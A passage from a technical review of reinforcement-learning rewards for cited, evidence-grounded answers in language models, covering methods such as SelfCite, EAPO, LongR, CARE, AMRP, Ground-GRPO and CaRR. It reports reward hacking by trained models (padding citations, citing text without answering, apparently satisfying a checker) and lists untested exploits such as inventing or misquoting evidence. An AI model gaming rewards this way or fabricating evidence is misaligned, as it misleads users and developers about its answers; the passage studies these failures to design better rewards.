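Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89–100% of those claims still carried a citation. The share from memory depends on how implausible the edit is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the edit moved a year by 2–5 years, 8.2% for 18–40 years and 16.3% for 120–200 years. A model may therefore use a passage normally but answer from memory when the edit is absurd.

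Redundant evidence affected this test too. An early version changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the right year in the heading "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

Abbas and colleagues then used their labels to evaluate other methods. They measured each with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen memory claim as more suspect than a randomly chosen context claim. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing:

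| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Checking whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |
| Probability drop | 0.59 |
| Probability hold | 0.67 |
| Removing all context, measured over the sentence | 0.70 |
| Removing all context, measured at the disputed value | 0.79 |

The deletion tests do poorly partly because a model can use a passage even when it already knows the answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any context for 220 of the claims, but for 191 of these it still followed the edited passage. In such cases, deleting the passage would leave the claim probable, which would wrongly suggest that the text didn't matter.

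This result doesn't show that SelfCite's reward fails at its own task, which is only to compare citations for the same statement. That task is easier because what the model already knows is the same for every candidate citation. Abbas and colleagues compared different claims with one another, and they computed the reward's two parts themselves instead of running the full system.

### EAPO: a learned judge of evidence

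Another option is to have a model read the evidence and judge it. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning*, did this with a method called EAPO. The model analyses the question, quotes its evidence, reasons from it and then answers. A scoring model reads the evidence from all six rollouts together and gives integer scores from 1 to 5, which a program rescales within the group to a value $R_e$ between 0 and 1. The total reward is

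$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,R_e + 0.6\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

Every 20 steps, Guan and colleagues retrained the scorer on cases where a high score went with a correct answer or a low score went with a wrong one. When they left the scorer unchanged, performance levelled off after about 50 steps.

EAPO beat training on answers alone for all three models. Average scores on eight long-context tests rose from 59.2 to 63.1 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, from 53.1 to 55.6 for the Instruct version, and from 53.8 to 55.0 for Qwen3-14B. The Thinking model's average fell back to 59.2 when the reward gave evidence a weight of 0.5 and the answer a weight of 0.4.

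Three annotators also read 100 questions that both the EAPO model and the answer-only model had answered correctly. They judged the quoted evidence sufficient for 97.3% of the EAPO model's responses and 92.6% of the answer-only model's. A model can quote sufficient evidence and still answer from memory, so this check doesn't measure whether the model used the evidence.

An earlier experiment by Guan and colleagues comes closer to measuring whether the text made a difference. They sampled several lines of reasoning for each question. The reasoning agreed in substance in 96.5% of cases when the quoted evidence was the same, and in 76.0% when it differed. Different evidence therefore changed the reasoning in some cases. In most it made no difference, perhaps because the quotations overlapped, or because the model could still see the full document or already knew the answer.

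The retraining rule has a weakness on questions that a model can answer from memory. Suppose the model recalls the right answer in a rollout but quotes useless evidence. If the scorer correctly gives the evidence a low score, the filter discards the case, because a low score doesn't match a correct answer. If the scorer wrongly gives it a high score, the filter keeps the case as a training example. Retraining could therefore teach the scorer to accept useless evidence. In the reported experiment, the scorer's accuracy at picking the best of six sets of evidence rose from 69% to 74% over 60 steps, so this problem didn't outweigh the gains from retraining.

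### Costs and exploits

All three methods avoid evidence labels during reinforcement or preference training, but they replace them with extra computation:

| | LongR | SelfCite | EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers needed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model that scores | Frozen 4B model | The model itself | 30B model, retrained every 20 steps |
| Scoring work | Two passes per quotation, one with the document | Two passes per candidate citation, one with almost the whole context | One reading of the evidence from each group |

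A larger verifier helped LongR only a little. The 8B model scored 34.59 with a 1.7B verifier, 36.23 with a 4B verifier and 36.83 with a 32B verifier. EAPO's 30B runs took about 72 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, and training the scorer took about 2. *LongR* criticises EAPO for the compute needed to retrain its scorer, but these figures suggest that retraining is a small part of the total.

SelfCite uses its scoring only during training, after which the model writes citations in the ordinary way. ContextCite, an earlier method, must remove random sets of sentences for every new response to estimate each sentence's influence. With 256 such removals, it reached a citation F1 of 68.9 on a similar model, compared with 77.9 for SelfCite after training.

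Models have exploited these rewards in two ways. LongR reports that models trained on its undivided difference quoted wordy or obscure text. SelfCite's models learned to cite more sentences. The best-scoring citations tend to be slightly longer than the originals, so a model can learn to prefer length. To limit this, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the shorter, rejected citations. Without this step, average citation length across the benchmark rose from 83.5 tokens to 152.9, and F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. With it, F1 rose to 71.5. Training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 still pushed the length to 195.2 tokens and F1 back down to 64.4, despite this step.

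Other exploits follow from the formulas, but the papers don't report them:

- *Quoting the question.* LongR's $L(s)$ leaves out the question, while $L(s \mid x,c)$ includes it. A model could therefore earn reward by putting the question's own words in brackets. Pham and colleagues' vacuity test guards against a similar trick by checking each sentence against the question alone.
- *Leaving out plain evidence.* LongR averages over quotations. A model that quotes a rare fact worth 0.91 and a necessary but ordinary sentence worth 0.38 earns 0.65, so it would earn more by dropping the ordinary sentence.
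- *Misquoting a detail.* LongR's paper describes no check that bracketed text is exact. In a 30-token quotation with $L(s) = 4$, a wrong digit that added 10 to the total surprise would lower the reward by only about 0.08.
- *Inventing evidence.* EAPO's scorer judges the evidence against the question, apparently without the document. A made-up quotation that states the answer clearly could score well, and the human check of sufficiency wouldn't catch it. A presence check would.

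SelfCite holds the statement fixed, which prevents another exploit. If a developer also used its reward to train the answers, a model could increase the probability drop by copying distinctive wording from the source. A model is unlikely to write "later of Mother Love Bone" unless that phrase is in its input, so removing the source would sharply lower the statement's probability, even if the model could name Andrew Wood's band without it.

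## Combining rewards for evidence with rewards for answers

CARE adds its rewards with weights of 0.7 for the answer, 0.1 for the format and 0.2 for exact quotation. A sum like this can reinforce bad responses even if each part measures something useful, because GRPO compares only the totals within a group.

Take the kitchen-safety notice again, and suppose that a model answers "Water" in all five rollouts. Every rollout has its tags in order, but only one copies its quotation exactly: "put water on burning oil". That rollout scores 0.3 and the other four score 0.1. The mean is 0.14 and the standard deviation is 0.08, so the advantages are

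$$\frac{0.3-0.14}{0.08} = +2.0 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.1-0.14}{0.08} = -0.5$$

This update comes entirely from the reward for the quotation. GRPO cancels that reward's small weight by dividing by the standard deviation, as it also does when every answer is right. A rollout would also get +2.0 for being the only one with the right answer. The update also makes the model more likely to answer "Water" after that quotation.

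This happens mainly on hard questions with short answers. CARE's answer reward measures word overlap, so longer answers will seldom all score exactly zero.

### Calculating a separate advantage for each reward

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this cancellation by computing an advantage for each reward separately, then taking their weighted sum. In the group above, the answer and format advantages are all zero, and the exact quotation gets 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4. A lone correct answer would get 0.7 × 2.0 = 1.4, so it again counts 3.5 times as much as the quotation. A final rescaling across the whole batch preserves this ratio.

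On a tool-use task, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% over five runs. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation also stops the weights from cancelling, but none of the responses from the model trained that way had the correct format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO.

Even when reward weights affect training, they may not produce the priorities a developer intends. In a maths experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded a 7B model for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was easier to earn, and halving its weight hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers raised accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. These experiments didn't involve citations,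 but quoting exactly is also often easier than answering correctly.

### Sums, geometric means and gates

Let $a$ be the answer score and $e$ the evidence score, both between 0 and 1. Three simple ways to combine them are

$$\text{sum: } \lambda_a a + \lambda_e e \qquad \text{geometric mean: } \sqrt{a\,e} \qquad \text{gate: } a\,e$$

When the rewards are summed, perfect evidence adds $\lambda_e$ whether or not the answer is right. Under the gate and the geometric mean, evidence adds nothing if the answer scores zero. The geometric mean rewards partial success more than the gate does. A right answer with an evidence score of 0.25 gets 0.5 under the geometric mean and 0.25 under the gate.

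RecaLLM and LongRLVR both mix these forms. RecaLLM's reward is

$$R = 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.4 \cdot \frac{a+e}{2} + 0.4\left(\sqrt{(a+0.01)(e+0.01)} - 0.01\right)$$

The small constants smooth the geometric mean, so that a right answer with no evidence earns 0.09 from it instead of zero. LongRLVR's full reward is

$$R = a + 0.1\,F + 0.9\,a\,F$$

where $F$ compares the chunks that the model lists with the labelled ones. It gives more weight to finding all the labelled chunks than to avoiding others, because a single missing chunk can make a question unanswerable. Most of the evidence reward passes through the gate $aF$, but a tenth of it doesn't depend on the answer.

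The table shows what four kinds of response earn if the format is correct. Good evidence means an exact quotation for CARE, enough overlap with the gold passages for RecaLLM, and exactly the labelled chunks for LongRLVR:

| Answer | Evidence | CARE | RecaLLM | LongRLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Good | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Right | Bad | 0.80 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Wrong | Good | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
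| Wrong | Bad | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

RecaLLM's reward gives a right answer with useless evidence the same score as a wrong answer with the right evidence. Whitecross and Rahimi keep the additive part so that the model still gets some signal early in training, when few responses get both the answer and the evidence right. Chen and colleagues kept an ungated term in LongRLVR for a similar reason, because the signal was too sparse without it. Performance also fell when none of the evidence reward depended on the answer.

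If every answer in a group is wrong, LongRLVR's 0.1 can produce the same advantages of +2.0 and −0.5 as CARE's 0.2. But LongRLVR's reward does less harm, because it reinforces a rollout that found the labelled evidence, which the model needs to learn to do on questions it can't yet answer. CARE's reward would reinforce any exact quotation.

The size of the evidence reward does matter once a rollout answers correctly. Suppose that in a group of $G$ rollouts, one has the right answer with bad evidence and earns $A$ more than a response with neither. Another has a wrong answer with good evidence and earns $B$ more, and the rest have neither. The average extra reward is $(A+B)/G$, so the wrong answer gets a positive advantage whenever

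$$B(G-1) > A$$

With CARE's five rollouts, the comparison is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 against 0.7, so training slightly reinforces the wrong answer. With LongRLVR's eight, it is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 against 1, so training discourages the wrong answer. LongRLVR's ungated term therefore helps a wrong answer mostly when no rollout is right. RecaLLM's $A$ and $B$ are equal, so both responses get the same positive advantage.

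### Aggregation-induced reward hacking

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fixed weights can cause reward hacking even if every individual reward is valid. Their argument has three steps:

1. A weighted sum gives the same total to very different responses. With equal weights, a correct answer without a citation can score the same as a well-cited response that doesn't answer the question.
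2. The model improves first on whichever reward is easiest to earn.
3. Once most rollouts take the easy route, few groups contain a response that succeeds at the harder task, so GRPO has little to reinforce and the model stays where it is.

This happened quickly in a maths experiment. The model earned up to one point each for accuracy, format and length, so a short, correctly formatted wrong answer could earn two of the three points. Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%.

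A model can also earn a full citation reward without answering the question, because the reward measures whether the cited text supports what the model wrote. Describing a relevant document is easier than extracting the one detail that the question asks for. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the retrieved text contains the correct answer, "Rob Davies". The model cites the right document and fluently describes the Department of Trade and Industry, but never gives the name.

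To measure this, they trained two models on questions with three retrieved passages each, giving equal weight to correctness and citation quality. On ELI5, a dataset of open-ended questions that call for explanations, Qwen3-4B's citation score rose from 38.99 to 44.62, while its correctness fell from 22.17 to 18.00. Both changes were larger for Llama-3.1-8B, whose citation score rose from 38.87 to 71.71 while its correctness fell from 21.67 to 14.83.

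The ELI5 test had only 200 questions, and each score comes from a single training run, so a fall of four points could be partly chance. The result is more convincing because both models' scores moved in the same direction. But on ASQA, fixed weights raised both scores for both models, so adding the rewards doesn't always cause this problem. Correctness on ASQA is based on short reference answers, which may be easier for a model to learn to supply than the claims used to score ELI5.

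### Adaptive weights

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), changes the weights during training. For each reward $i$ it tracks a running average $\mu_i$, a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the average, $\Delta_i$. It then computes

$$U_i = \underbrace{\text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big)}_{\text{lagging}} \cdot \underbrace{\left(1 + \lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\right)}_{\text{unstable}} \cdot \underbrace{\text{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i)}_{\text{stalled}}$$

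where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the $\mu_i$, and $\text{softplus}(x) = \ln(1+e^x)$ is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative $x$ and close to $x$ for large $x$. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to $\mu_i$ to avoid division by zero.) The weights are the $U_i$, rescaled to average 1.

Suppose correctness averages 0.2 and citation quality averages 0.6, both have a standard deviation of 0.2, and neither is changing. With the settings for ELI5 ($k_s = 10$, $\lambda = 0.5$), the lagging terms are 2.13 for correctness and 0.13 for citation quality. The instability terms are 1.50 and 1.17, and the last terms are equal. After rescaling, correctness has a weight of 1.91 and citation quality has a weight of 0.09.

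The results below give correctness first and citation quality second. The simpler rule also gives more weight to lower-scoring rewards, but ignores instability and progress:

| Model and test | Before training | Fixed weights | Simpler rule | AMRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ELI5 | 22.2 / 39.0 | 18.0 / 44.6 | 21.2 / 60.5 | 23.5 / 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ELI5 | 21.7 / 38.9 | 14.8 / 71.7 | 49.7 / 70.1 | 65.3 / 77.0 |
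| Qwen3-4B, ASQA | 52.1 / 57.9 | 58.8 / 82.8 | 58.9 / 89.8 | 63.9 / 89.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASQA | 45.8 / 54.7 | 60.0 / 90.3 | 56.5 / 88.1 | 66.1 / 93.8 |

AMRP did better than fixed weights on both measures in all four cases. Its advantage over the simpler rule is less clear for Qwen3-4B, which scored slightly higher on citations under that rule.

Llama's correctness on ELI5 tripled, from 21.7 to 65.3, a suspiciously large gain compared with Qwen's 1.3 points. A checking model judges correctness on ELI5, and the same kind of check served as the reward. Llama may therefore have learned to satisfy the checker rather than to answer three times as many questions well, a problem that reweighting the rewards wouldn't fix.

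Adaptive weights don't solve the problem of the five "Water" answers either. If only the quotation reward varies within a group, GRPO's division cancels that reward's weight, whether it is 0.2 or 0.002. AMRP only affects groups in which at least two rewards vary.

In the maths experiment, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy was 55.9% before training. GRPO with fixed weights lowered it to 37.5%, while AMRP raised it to 60.7%. Keeping the fixed weights but using GDPO's separate advantages gave 52.5%, which was still below the starting accuracy but shows that much of the drop came from the way GRPO combined the rewards.

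### Ground-GRPO: answering, citing and refusing

The rewards so far assume that the text contains an answer. If it doesn't, the grounded response is a refusal, which Pham and colleagues' Authored-Sentence Credit discouraged. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, reward refusal separately, using a method called Ground-GRPO. It has two stages:

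1. The model trains on 300 questions that the supplied documents answer. A statement that contains a reference answer earns 0.5. If the cited documents support it, it earns another 0.5, and if they don't, it loses 0.5.
2. The model then trains on 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable from the documents, with an added reward for deciding correctly whether to answer.

Leaving out the points for format, a response with a single statement earns the following in the second stage:

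| Response | Documents contain the answer | Documents don't contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, good citation | 1.5 | 0 |
| Right answer, bad citation | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | Up to 1 |

A right answer with a bad citation earns no more than a wrong answer. This discourages the model from recalling an answer and attaching any document to it, but it doesn't prevent post-rationalization.

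The table also determines when it pays to refuse. Let $q$ be the probability that the documents contain the answer, and $g$ the average reward for the statement itself when they do. Answering earns $q(0.5+g)$ on average and refusing earns about $1-q$, so answering earns more when

$$q > \frac{1}{1.5+g}$$

If the model finds the right answer 60% of the time and gives proper citations for half of those answers, $g$ is 0.3, and the model should answer when $q$ is above 56%. Removing the penalty for bad citations raises $g$ to 0.45 and lowers this threshold to 51%.

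Removing the penalty during training had a much larger effect. Models then answered nearly every question, although the documents contained answers to only 64% of the questions in ASQA, 30% in QAMPARI (whose questions have lists of answers) and 21% in ELI5. On QAMPARI, Qwen3-8B's score for deciding correctly whether to answer fell from 68.0 to 22.8. For Qwen3-4B, however, removing the penalty slightly improved overall results.

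Sim and colleagues measured overall performance by averaging scores for correctness, citations and refusal. Training in both stages raised this average by 6.8% compared with the second stage alone and by 12.5% compared with the first alone. The refusal score rose most, by 15.8% on average. On ExpertQA, which wasn't in the training data, a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 97.7% of questions after the second stage alone and 45.5% after both, while its refusal score rose from 27.0 to 63.8.

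It isn't obvious why practice on answerable questions should improve refusal. Sim and colleagues suggest that training all three behaviours at once makes the reward too noisy. A model that has learned to locate an answer may also be better at recognising when there isn't one.

The method also failed in some cases. Without step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B went from answering almost nothing to answering everything, and Qwen3-4B's overall score on ASQA fell from 58.2 to 55.5. Another model was asked who has scored the most goals in world football. Its reasoning concluded with Josef Bican, at 805 goals, but its response to the user was that it couldn't find an answer. An extra reward for consistency between reasoning and response made such contradictions rarer but lowered the overall score by 1.2% on average.

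### CaRR: connecting the evidence to the answer

A response can also cite facts that have nothing to do with its answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv et al., 2026) introduces Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) to prevent this in models that search the web over many steps.

Before training, a language model splits each question into simple statements with placeholders for the unknown names. The question about Mother Love Bone would give three:

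- X was a member of Mother Love Bone.
- X died just before the release of "Apple".
- X used to be in the band Y, which is the answer.

After each rollout, a judging model applies three tests to each statement. The response must name everything the statement refers to, and the pages the response cites must support the statement with those names filled in. A chain of supported statements must also link the statement to the final answer.

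Suppose a model names Andrew Wood, cites pages that confirm the first two statements, and answers "Pearl Jam". No page confirms that Wood was in Pearl Jam, so the third statement fails. The other two are true and supported, but nothing connects them to Pearl Jam, so the score is zero out of three. Without the last test, the score would be two out of three. If the model answered "Malfunkshun" without naming Wood, the model would also score zero, because every statement mentions him.

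The total reward is

$$R = 0.7\,a + 0.3\,a\,\hat e$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat e$ is the share of statements that pass, divided by the highest share in the group. A right answer therefore earns between 0.7 and 1, and a wrong one always earns nothing. In the earlier group of five "Water" answers, this formula would give every rollout zero, so the quotation couldn't drive an update.

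Zhang and colleagues compared this reward with an answer reward alone on four difficult search benchmarks. It raised a 4B model's average score by 5.1 points when the model had a limit of 64,000 tokens and by 8.0 points at 128,000. The gains for a 30B model were 2.6 and 6.0 points. They also trained the 4B model with parts of the method changed. These are percentages of correct answers at the 128,000-token limit on BrowseComp, which has questions about facts that are hard to find online, and on its Chinese counterpart:

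| Reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 14.7 | 17.5 |
| Full CaRR | 17.5 | 24.7 |
| Without the test that the response gives every name | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Without the test of connection to the answer | 15.1 | 20.8 |
| Evidence reward for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 |

Without the connection test, the model learned to find names that fitted isolated statements but had nothing to do with its answer. Rewarding evidence in wrong answers as well as right ones hurt the model more, and it did worse on all four benchmarks than a model rewarded only for its answers.

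Zhang and colleagues' explanation matches the arithmetic. When a group has few right answers, some wrong ones get positive advantages. With eight rollouts, an evidence reward of 0.3 and an answer reward of 0.7, $B(G-1)$ is 2.1, three times $A$. LongRLVR's ungated evidence reward of 0.1 stays below the threshold, which may be why it helped there. The two methods also differ in what they reward, since LongRLVR compares the model's selection with labelled passages and CaRR relies on a judging model.

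CaRR targets a shortcut in which the model answers from part of a question and ignores the rest. During training on answers alone, the models made fewer and fewer searches and tended to settle on an answer that fitted the last few conditions. The BrowseComp questions that every version of the 30B model solved had about 10.1 statements each. The model connected 4.5 of them to its answer before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after training on answers alone and 5.2 after CaRR. CaRR therefore reversed the decline, but about half of the statements still had no supported link to the answer.

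CaRR needs no evidence labels because the statements to check come from the questions. This works for artificial questions built from several explicit conditions, but an open-ended request may not specify what a good answer has to satisfy. The judging model can also make mistakes, although it agreed with human reviewers on 95.1% of the 164 statements they checked.
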